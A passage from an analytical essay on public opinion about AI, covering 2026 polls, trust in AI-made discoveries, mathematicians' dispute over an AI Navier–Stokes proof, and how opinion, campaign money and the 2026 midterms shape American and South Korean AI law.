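Gallup's 2026 survey offered a middle answer, and 52% chose it, saying AI did equal amounts of harm and good. Another 39% said it did more harm, and 9% said more good. Critics were a minority, but they outnumbered enthusiasts by more than four to one. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 38% were very concerned about AI and 6% were very excited. If only people with strong feelings spoke up, most of what people heard about AI would be critical, but the majority who stayed silent would not be supporters.

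Many of the people in the middle have mixed feelings rather than none. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average answer was 57. These people could join either side, depending on whether the issue is losing a useful tool or letting a company do as it likes.

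### Liking the tool and approving of the industry

People seem to keep their opinion of AI tools separate from their opinion of the companies that make them. In Pew's February survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Half of adults use chatbots, so about six in ten users thought chatbots made them more productive. Yet about six in ten adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to be good.

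DHM Research's *Californians Are Using AI at Work, But Still Doubt Its Payoff* (2026) found that 54% of employed Californians used AI at work at least sometimes. Most expected AI to hurt the state's economy and widen inequality, and those who used it day to day were only modestly more optimistic.

Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen fastest among young people, who use AI the most. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s with at least some of this trust dropped from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, and 41% had none. Better chatbots may do little to restore it, because attitudes to AI partly reflect trust in institutions, which doesn't depend on how well the software works. For *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times. Those with more political trust, especially in the European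 Union, had more positive attitudes to AI.

People's opinion of the AI industry and its effect on society probably matters more to most political decisions about AI than their opinion of the tools. Political scientists have found since the 1970s that people's votes often follow their view of the national economy more closely than their own finances. Similarly, someone who finds a chatbot useful can still vote against a data centre, support a lawsuit over a teenager's death or want the government to inspect new models, since none of these would take the chatbot away.

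Whether people like AI tools matters more when a law would take those tools away. In January 2025 the video app TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, went offline in the United States under a law that Congress had passed by large majorities. It returned within a day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. A ban on popular chatbots would meet similar resistance, but a limit on frontier development would do so only if companies persuaded users that it threatened the products they already had. In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, a single session with ChatGPT reduced support for government limits, which suggests that such an appeal might work on some people.

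## How do people respond to discoveries made by AI?

Most people will probably learn from the news that AI has found a drug or proved a theorem, and a doctor may later offer them the drug. Few will ever use the AI systems that make these discoveries. Someone who dislikes AI may doubt the result, or believe it but resent that it came from AI. They may refuse to use products based on it, or object to how a company did the research, for example if it didn't credit other people's work. These reactions have very different effects, since a patient who refuses a drug loses its benefit, while a mathematician who resents a proof can still build on it.

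### Trust in AI advances and in other science

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, tested whether people trust AI advances less than other scientific advances. In March and April 2024, 1,491 American adults from a nationally representative panel read short texts about scientific advances. About half, chosen at random, read about AI advances in linguistics, medicine and dating, while the others read about advances in the same subjects that did not involve AI. After each text, they rated how much they trusted the advance, how well they understood it, whether it could benefit humanity, and whether it made them afraid or excited.

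People trusted the AI advance less in all three subjects. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a gap of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Subject | AI text | Non-AI text | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | A treatment for ovarian cancer, tested in mice | 0.23 |
| Linguistics | The language models behind ChatGPT | How babies learn language from its rhythm | 0.75 |
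| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | What happens in the brain when people fall in love | 1.22 |

The gap was smallest in medicine, where a mistake could do the most harm. Nikolova and Angrisani estimated that people's other answers could account for 90% of the gap in medicine, 64% in dating and 46% in linguistics. In medicine, the main factor was that the AI advance excited people less, while fear made up only about 8% of the explained part. Fear was the largest factor in linguistics, and doubt about the benefit to society was the largest in dating. These shares don't prove what caused the distrust, because people gave all their ratings straight after reading, and a general dislike of a text could have lowered every rating at once.

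A bigger problem is that the two groups read about different things. Trusting a finding about the brain only requires believing it, while trusting Replika might mean confiding in it. The text on language models mentioned ChatGPT's poems about "sentient farts", which may have made readers trust it less. The medical texts were more alike, but the AI software had reduced missed diagnoses in clinical trials, while the treatment in the other text had worked only in cells and mice. Readers arguably had more reason to trust the AI, so the small gap may understate their distrust. They may also have found a possible cure more exciting than a better test.

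The AI texts all described AI products, not discoveries made by AI, so the experiment mostly compares trust in products with trust in scientific findings. A better test would describe the same discovery to all participants and tell only half of them that AI had made it.

Nearly all of the distrust of AI in medicine came from women, among whom the gap was 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 among men. Both medical texts were about cancers that affect women, so women may have been thinking about a test that a doctor could use on them, while men were judging it for other people. This evidence is only suggestive, because Nikolova and Angrisani made the comparison after the main analysis and women also trusted AI less in the other two subjects.

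### How Americans see AI scientists

People may also judge a discovery by who made it. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, used Annenberg surveys to compare Americans' views of AI scientists with their views of climate scientists and scientists in general. Random samples of more than 1,500 adults rated each group on 13 qualities, from 1 (least favourable) to 5 (most favourable).

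In February 2025, Americans rated AI scientists 3.65 for competence, not far below the 3.91 they gave scientists in general. The difference was more than twice as large for trustworthiness, at 2.97 and 3.56. AI scientists' lowest score was 2.33, for avoiding unintended consequences. Americans apparently doubt these scientists' caution and motives more than their ability, so many could believe an AI discovery and still dislike its source. But the term "AI scientists" may have made people think of engineers at OpenAI rather than a biologist who uses AI to look for antibiotics. People might respond more favorably to the biologist's results.

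Political views made less difference to opinions of AI scientists than to opinions of other scientists. Liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did in 2025, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 points for climate scientists in 2023. Political views also didn't predict whether people wanted the federal government to fund AI research. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says that AI has not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Democrats have since become more hostile to AI than Republicans. If that hostility extends to discoveries, a vaccine designed with AI could divide the parties as the Covid-19 vaccines did, perhaps with Democrats more reluctant than Republicans to take it.

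### Would patients accept AI in medicine?

Patients resist medical AI when it takes a doctor's place. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when told a doctor would do it, and about 27% when told a computer would. The researchers had described the doctor and the computer as equally accurate. In further experiments, people worried that a computer would overlook what was unusual about them. Their resistance disappeared when the computer only advised a doctor, or when the patient was somebody else.

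Pew found a similar pattern in December 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Six in ten Americans said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment, yet 65% would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening. People may have imagined AI making the decisions in the first case and assisting the doctor in the second.

We can't infer much from either finding about drugs that AI has helped to design, because patients never deal with the AI system. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, a general-reader summary of Nikolova and Angrisani's experiment, gives the example of halicin, an antibiotic that kills resistant bacteria. An AI system found it by searching through compounds faster than researchers could. A doctor could prescribe such a drug like any other, and a patient with a dangerous infection has little reason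 to ask how chemists found it. Europeans who refuse genetically modified food accept insulin from modified bacteria, which suggests that sick people care more about whether a medicine works than how it was made. Vaccines are more exposed to hostility because healthy people have to agree to take them.

AI has already improved one common medical test. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly divided about 106,000 women at breast screening into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other, AI software marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so one radiologist could read most scans and two could read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no more false alarms. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer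 cancers diagnosed between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial's design shows how medical AI can spread without most patients making a decision about it, although the trial measured cancers and not opinions. The women learned of the trial in their screening invitation and took part unless they opted out. Radiologists also stayed in charge, an arrangement that Longoni and her colleagues found people don't resist. A health service that adopted the software would mainly have to persuade its doctors and managers.

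### Mathematicians and the Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematicians can check an AI result far more thoroughly than patients can. They got a very important one to check in September 2026, when OpenAI announced that its AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The system proved that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed grow without limit in a finite time. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and took 88 hours.

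OpenAI also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This left little room to doubt the result, so people argued mostly about credit. *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026), quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who wrote that a Lean check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" or show that the discovery process was fair.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had been working privately on related problems for about a year, using AI models from both companies. Buckmaster says they obtained key results in August and were turning difficult machine-written arguments into readable papers. OpenAI says it began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, and had its proof by 5 September. Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI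 researcher then twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because of his employer. The Pioneer notes that accounts of these private conversations differ. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to other research.

The economist Joshua Gans observed that this should have been one of the most exciting weeks in mathematics, but that mathematicians spent it worrying about how the solution was found. In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), he compares their loss to that of library users, who used to find interesting books by chance while looking for others.

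### What mathematicians object to

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a joint declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians who struggle with a famous problem usually develop new methods, which others simplify and teach until students can learn them from a textbook. If companies rush out one answer after another, nobody has time to do this work or to credit the earlier research behind each answer.

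By 16 September the declaration had more than 7,200 signatories. Terence Tao, one of the original 25, had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, as Howlett recounts in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Tao had used AI a great deal and knew it well. He objected to companies that he thought were racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society.

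Mathematicians had already asked for restraint in June. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), written by a working group of 16 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, reserves credit for humans and asks that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, not only in press releases. It also calls for much more public oversight of the AI industry. It asks mathematicians who can't find a tool that fits their values to consider whether keeping those values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's committee on publishing, calls AI a fantastic research assistant when people use it honestly, but describes most of what is going on as "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

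A delay is easier to accept in pure mathematics than in medicine. If the Navier–Stokes proof had arrived a year later, few people outside mathematics would have lost anything. Patients could die waiting for a new antibiotic, and most patients would not care whether chemists learned much from its discovery.

Some mathematicians reject the medallists' argument. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, who works on AI at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at what universities reward.

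In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, says that mathematics is in crisis but that the letter describes only one kind of mathematician. Some mathematicians care most about understanding and solve problems to reach it, while others, including Gowers, care most about solving problems. He says OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has not paid him. He also has reason to resent AI, because his group at Cambridge had been trying to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models have removed one of the main reasons for that work.

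Fear for jobs also affects how people respond. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) argue that the personal stakes are highest for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who have heard a lot from Fields medallists and AI companies but had few chances to speak for themselves. András Juhász, an Oxford professor, admits that he fears for his own job. But in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working, and that people conflate their worries about work with the aims of research.

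Other mathematicians assume that AI will keep producing proofs and have started to adapt. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October some of them set up a public project to correct OpenAI's write-ups by adding missing citations and clarifying proofs. The Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics research, launched a $15 million programme to help mathematicians deal with AI, partly funded by OpenAI and Anthropic. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities give credit for explaining why a result is true, as they have long done for proving it.

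AI's success has also made some mathematicians more worried about AI in general. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians, all Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the risk AI poses to humanity's survival. Green (2026) says in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, that the speed of development is very worrying. The letter is evidence that a discovery can increase alarm about AI, as Slovic's work on dread suggested. But the signatories understand the results unusually well, and people who have never heard of Navier–Stokes may feel nothing.

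### Scientists in other fields

Scientists in other fields seem less hostile to AI, or at least more worried about other problems. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that shrinking federal funding was by far respondents' greatest worry in an American Institute of Physics survey, followed by public trust in science and by AI.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and its partners, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half used some form of AI every day. The scientists estimated that it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. In OpenAI's study, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the respondents were academics who had joined a ChatGPT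 plan for researchers, and scientists who dislike AI are unlikely to have joined. Both companies also sell the products they were studying.

The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI output. The same problem has reached arXiv, the website where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before journal review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, *Times Higher Education* reported.

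The cap applies to papers written with or without AI, so it is more a way to ration moderators' time than a protest against AI. It will rarely delay a major discovery, because few people make more than two a month, but it could hold up researchers who use AI to produce many small but sound results.

### Which reactions could slow a discovery?

Refusing to use a discovery can do more than any other response to keep it from people, but the effect depends on who refuses. A few patients who don't want AI to read their scans will make little difference to hospitals' use of it, but a radiologists' association or medical regulator that opposed the system could keep it out of a whole country. Vaccines are the main case where individual refusals matter, because millions of people have to agree to take them. Refusal could also be common where AI replaces someone people want to deal with, such as a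 therapist.

Doubt about a result delays it only until somebody checks it. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but a new drug needs years of trials whether or not AI designed it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that AI can produce wrong arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, so some doubt is useful. The greater danger to good results may be a shortage of people to check them. Someone with a sound discovery could wait months while reviewers work through many weak papers, even if none of the reviewers is hostile to AI.

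Resentment of a discovery's source probably has the least effect by itself. Mathematicians are correcting OpenAI's write-ups without pay, which makes the company's results easier to use, even though many of them may dislike how OpenAI behaved. Resentment could matter more for research that depends on public money, but Walter and colleagues found that Americans' views of AI scientists predicted support for funding more weakly than their views of other scientists did.

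Objections to how companies pursue discoveries are more likely to affect future discoveries than those already made. Torres reports that two mathematicians, Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, suspect their conversations with ChatGPT about an open problem contributed to OpenAI's proof of it. The allegation comes from social media posts, but researchers who believe it may avoid sharing their best ideas with AI tools. The Leiden working group also wants authors to be able to keep their papers out of training data, which would leave companies with less new mathematics to train on.

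Mathematicians could also decline to explain what AI has proved. The Fields medallists wrote that AI's ideas would never become "fully alive" without people willing to develop and teach them. This gives mathematicians some bargaining power, though companies can hire mathematicians and may get their AI systems to write better explanations. A boycott would probably delay people's understanding of AI's results more than it would delay the results.

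## Can hostile opinion change AI law?

Mathematicians can refuse to help AI companies, but only governments can set rules that every company has to follow. Most Americans say they want stricter rules for AI, yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI safety. Political scientists have spent decades comparing what people say they want in polls with what governments then do. Their results help explain why such a large majority has achieved so little in Washington and why it might achieve more in 2027.

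### When policy follows opinion

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro compared changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. The two often moved in the same direction, especially for large, lasting shifts in opinion on salient issues. They also found that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but they warned against concluding that American governments generally do what the public wants.

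Opinion on AI meets two of these conditions. Concern rose substantially between 2021 and 2023 and has stayed high since. But the issue was not salient, and salience can matter more to a politician than the size of a majority. Suppose that 700 of a district's 1,000 voters want stricter AI rules and 300 don't, but only 10 of the 700 and 20 of the 300 would change their vote over it. A candidate who sides with the majority gains 10 votes and loses 20. If a scandal raises the number of majority voters who would change their vote from 10 to 50, the same position gains the candidate 30 votes overall, even though the majority hasn't grown.

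Benjamin Page later doubted that public opinion had caused much of the agreement between opinion and policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each within four years. They compared the views of middle-income people with those of people richer than 90% of the population, and with the positions of organised interest groups.

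Taken alone, the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. That link almost vanished once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. A proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many middle-income people supported it. When support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five, the chance rose from about 18% to 45%. The chance was 16% for proposals that interest groups strongly opposed and 47% for those they strongly favoured. Business groups had nearly twice the influence of groups with a mass membership, mainly because there were more business groups.

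These results are easy to exaggerate, because the rich and the middle usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, went back to the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, which is not significantly different from an even split. So much agreement makes it very hard to tell statistically which group a government is listening to. Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but think this is mostly because richer people want them too. Neither study measures the influence of billionaires, since the "rich" in both are people at the 90th percentile of income.

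### Stopping a policy and starting one

The essay *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argued that public opinion is better at stopping changes than at starting them. The 185 disagreements between the middle and the rich allow a rough test of this. The middle got its way in 63% of cases when it opposed a change that the rich wanted, but in only 26% when it wanted a change that the rich opposed.

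So the essay is right about the outcomes, but public opinion may not be the reason. Most proposals in the United States fail no matter who opposes them, because a bill has to pass two chambers and get past the president. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. These obstacles help people who oppose a change, much as licensing helped opponents of nuclear power.

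Public hostility can block a law more easily than it can get one passed. This often helps AI companies, because people who want to stop frontier development need a new law. Opponents have the easier task when the companies want Congress to pass a law, such as one to override the states' own AI rules.

### Why demand for rules may fade

If Congress does pass a law, the public may lose interest in a second one. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, the public's demand for more of a policy is the difference between how much it wants and how much it already has:

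R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy people prefer, P is the actual level, and R is the demand for more. A thermostat works the same way, turning off the heat once the room is warm enough.

Wlezien tested this on federal spending, using surveys conducted almost every year from 1973 in which Americans said whether the government spent too much, too little or about the right amount on defence and five areas of social policy. When Congress approved more money, fewer people wanted a further increase. The level of spending people preferred could also change. For example, Americans wanted more defence spending when they disliked the Soviet Union more.

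Suppose, for illustration, that the public's preferred level of AI regulation is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the current level is 20. Demand for more regulation is the difference, 40. A new law that raises the current level to 50 would cut demand to 10, even if people were no happier about AI than before. An alarming accident could then raise the preferred level to 80 and demand to 30.

The opportunity a backlash offers may also be temporary because people could come to believe, perhaps too soon, that the government has dealt with the problem. Opposition could then weaken before anyone has benefited from AI. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (Niskanen Center, 2022) discusses research suggesting that people learn the direction of policy from newspapers and television. A weak law with a well-publicised signing ceremony might therefore satisfy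 them almost as much as a strong one.

Wlezien expected the model to work only where policy is salient and clearly defined. Most people can grasp that the defence budget has gone up, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a rule on testing AI models is strict, and many might not hear of it at all. In that case, public demand for regulation would stay the same.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

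On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hardly anyone told pollsters that AI decided their vote. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll from late October in which people could name any issue. Less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, compared with 22% who named the economy. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

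In an NBC exit poll, however, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026). The gap again probably comes from how the pollsters asked the question. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) better shows how little the issue moved people between parties. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre in their area, and most of them still voted for Republican candidates.

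Candidates still behaved as if AI mattered. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a count quoted in Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democrats' advertising spending, just ahead of crime. Campaigns don't usually spend money on subjects that voters ignore. They may also have used AI to talk about things that voters cared about more, such as electricity bills, jobs and corruption. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was changing faster and that they had less control over it, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

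Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Republican and Democratic areas voted much alike, as the law professor Nathaniel Persily told the same panel. These votes avoided the problem of salience, because people were voting only on data centres and could oppose them without abandoning their party.

AI's effect on the contests between candidates is much harder to find. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost had records in favour of speeding up AI. This means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records. If about 87% of all House Republicans did, we would expect about 13 of any 15 losers to have them even if AI made no difference. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits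 the Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI didn't decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The polls fit Hashim's view better, though an issue that changes one vote in a hundred can decide a very close race.

### What the campaign money achieved

AI companies and their critics both spent heavily through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, counts $79 million across 68 races for Congress. Gage, using a different tracker, counts $72.3 million, of which groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million and their opponents $44.4 million.

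| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost the three races that Gage counts as competitive; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million | Binding safety rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
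| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI companies' money a political liability | All the candidates they opposed lost |

Party explains these results better than AI does. In Florida's 25th district, the two big networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. The perfect record in the last row, usually given as 11 wins out of 11, counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the national swing to Democrats.

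A June Democratic primary in New York City is a better test, because every candidate belonged to the same party. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's spending against Bores still left a supporter of regulation as the nominee.

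The spending may have mattered more for its effect on politicians. When Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, legislators had reason to fear that supporting AI regulation would bring many attack ads. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that its donations had dried up by October 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI groups changing tactics after meeting opposition from both parties. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of these groups now. If so, hostile opinion will have helped regulation by making the industry's money less useful, even though few people voted on AI.

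### The states act first

State governments have passed most of the American laws on AI, and public opinion doesn't explain them well. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Polls found majorities in favour of the bill, though critics disputed the polls' wording. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

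Most people seem to have favoured regulation both times, so their support can't explain why one bill failed and the other succeeded. The second bill demanded less of companies and met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it, and a panel of experts Newsom had appointed recommended similar measures. This fits Gilens and Page's results, in which a proposal's chances improved when organised interests stopped opposing it. Public opinion may still have made it awkward for Newsom to veto both bills. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's.

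Laws to protect children from chatbots have come more from particular tragedies than from general hostility to AI. California passed one in 2025 after parents blamed chatbots for their teenagers' suicides. It requires operators to have a plan for responding to suicidal users and to remind children that they are not talking to a person. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill at about the same time, after the industry had lobbied against it. So the deaths put the subject on the agenda without determining how strict the law would be.

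State attorneys general can act without waiting for a legislature, and voters elect most of them. Eight sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, Hashim and Irwin report. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised a lawsuit against OpenAI in his 2026 election campaign. Public hostility to AI gave these officials a reason to tell voters that they were suing over the alleged harms.

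### The fight over federal pre-emption

AI companies dislike following different rules in different states, and many want Congress to pre-empt, or override, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. Supporters tried to revive the idea in a defence bill later that year and failed again.

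Public opinion probably contributed to these defeats by making it easier for senators to agree with state officials. Polls showed that most people opposed the ban, but very few were thinking about AI laws in the summer of 2025. State officials were much more active. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their powers, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect a state law against AI imitations of musicians.

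After Congress refused to block state AI laws, President Donald Trump tried to do so by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge the laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the states kept legislating. Trump had also revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

By autumn 2026 Trump's statements were harder to predict. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

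The task force looks more like a response to security fears than to voters. According to Hashim and Irwin, at its first meeting it commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity and biosecurity and of losing control of AI models, and asked an official to set up an incident-reporting system. Voters worried more about jobs and electricity bills. The remark about guardrails came around the time of the election and could have been an attempt to please voters. If so, losing the election didn't make Trump go further, since he rejected strict regulation about two weeks later.

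### South Korea's law without a backlash

South Korea's experience suggests that hostile opinion is not the main cause of AI laws. In Pew's 2025 survey, South Koreans were much less worried about AI than Americans were, yet their National Assembly passed a general AI law almost unanimously in December 2024. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to label content made with AI and to manage the risks of systems used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. It also supports the AI industry, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

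South Korean politicians presented the law as a way to make the country a leading AI power whose products people could trust. That goal was easier to agree on than restraining the industry. The National Assembly also has only one chamber, so a bill has fewer stages at which it can fail than in the US Congress. Pew conducted its survey after the vote, so the law may have reassured some people, but it had not yet taken effect and is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

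A scandal had a more obvious influence on a narrower law. In the late summer of 2024, South Koreans learned that people were sharing fake sexual images of schoolgirls and other women in online chat groups, and protests followed in Seoul. Within weeks the National Assembly made it a crime to possess or view such images. Legislators were responding to fury about one use of AI, while people remained fairly relaxed about AI in general. The European Union also began its AI legislation without a backlash, as the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared.

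### What the new Congress could do

Congress could regulate frontier development in 2027. The main proposal so far is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Hashim predicts that within the first few months of the year Congress will pass a stronger law that requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models and overrides fewer state laws. Smith (2026) is more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, predicting that a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible but that the patchwork of state laws will survive.

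A strong bill would need Republican votes. Hashim's count on the morning after the election gave Democrats up to 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the usual way to block a bill there. Without Trump's signature, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, so at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks that losing so badly could persuade Trump to sign, but made that prediction two weeks before Trump came out against robust regulation.

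Democrats may not agree among themselves either. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that many different kinds of Democrat won and that they agree on little about AI. Some want to punish AI companies, others want safety tests, and some represent places that would welcome the investment. Mamo told the Newsweek panel that he didn't think anybody had a robust answer yet to workers' fears about their jobs.

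Politicians can act on a mandate that voters didn't clearly give them. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that the midterms showed support for AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), the political scientists Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied elections that Washington read as mandates, including Ronald Reagan's victory in 1980. They found that members of Congress shifted their votes towards the supposed mandate for a while, then returned to their usual voting patterns. If Congress responds to the 2026 midterms in the same way, supporters of AI regulation will have only months to pass it.

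Public hostility would help such a law pass, but probably wouldn't determine its contents. Few voters asked for frontier models to require government approval. That idea comes from researchers, safety groups and some legislators, and Anthropic has paid for much of the campaign for binding safety rules. Gilens and Page found that business groups seldom oppose each other over a proposed policy, which is one reason they are so influential. But they are divided over AI, and with rich companies and donors on both sides, politicians are freer than usual to follow the majority.

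## Has opposition slowed the building and use of AI?

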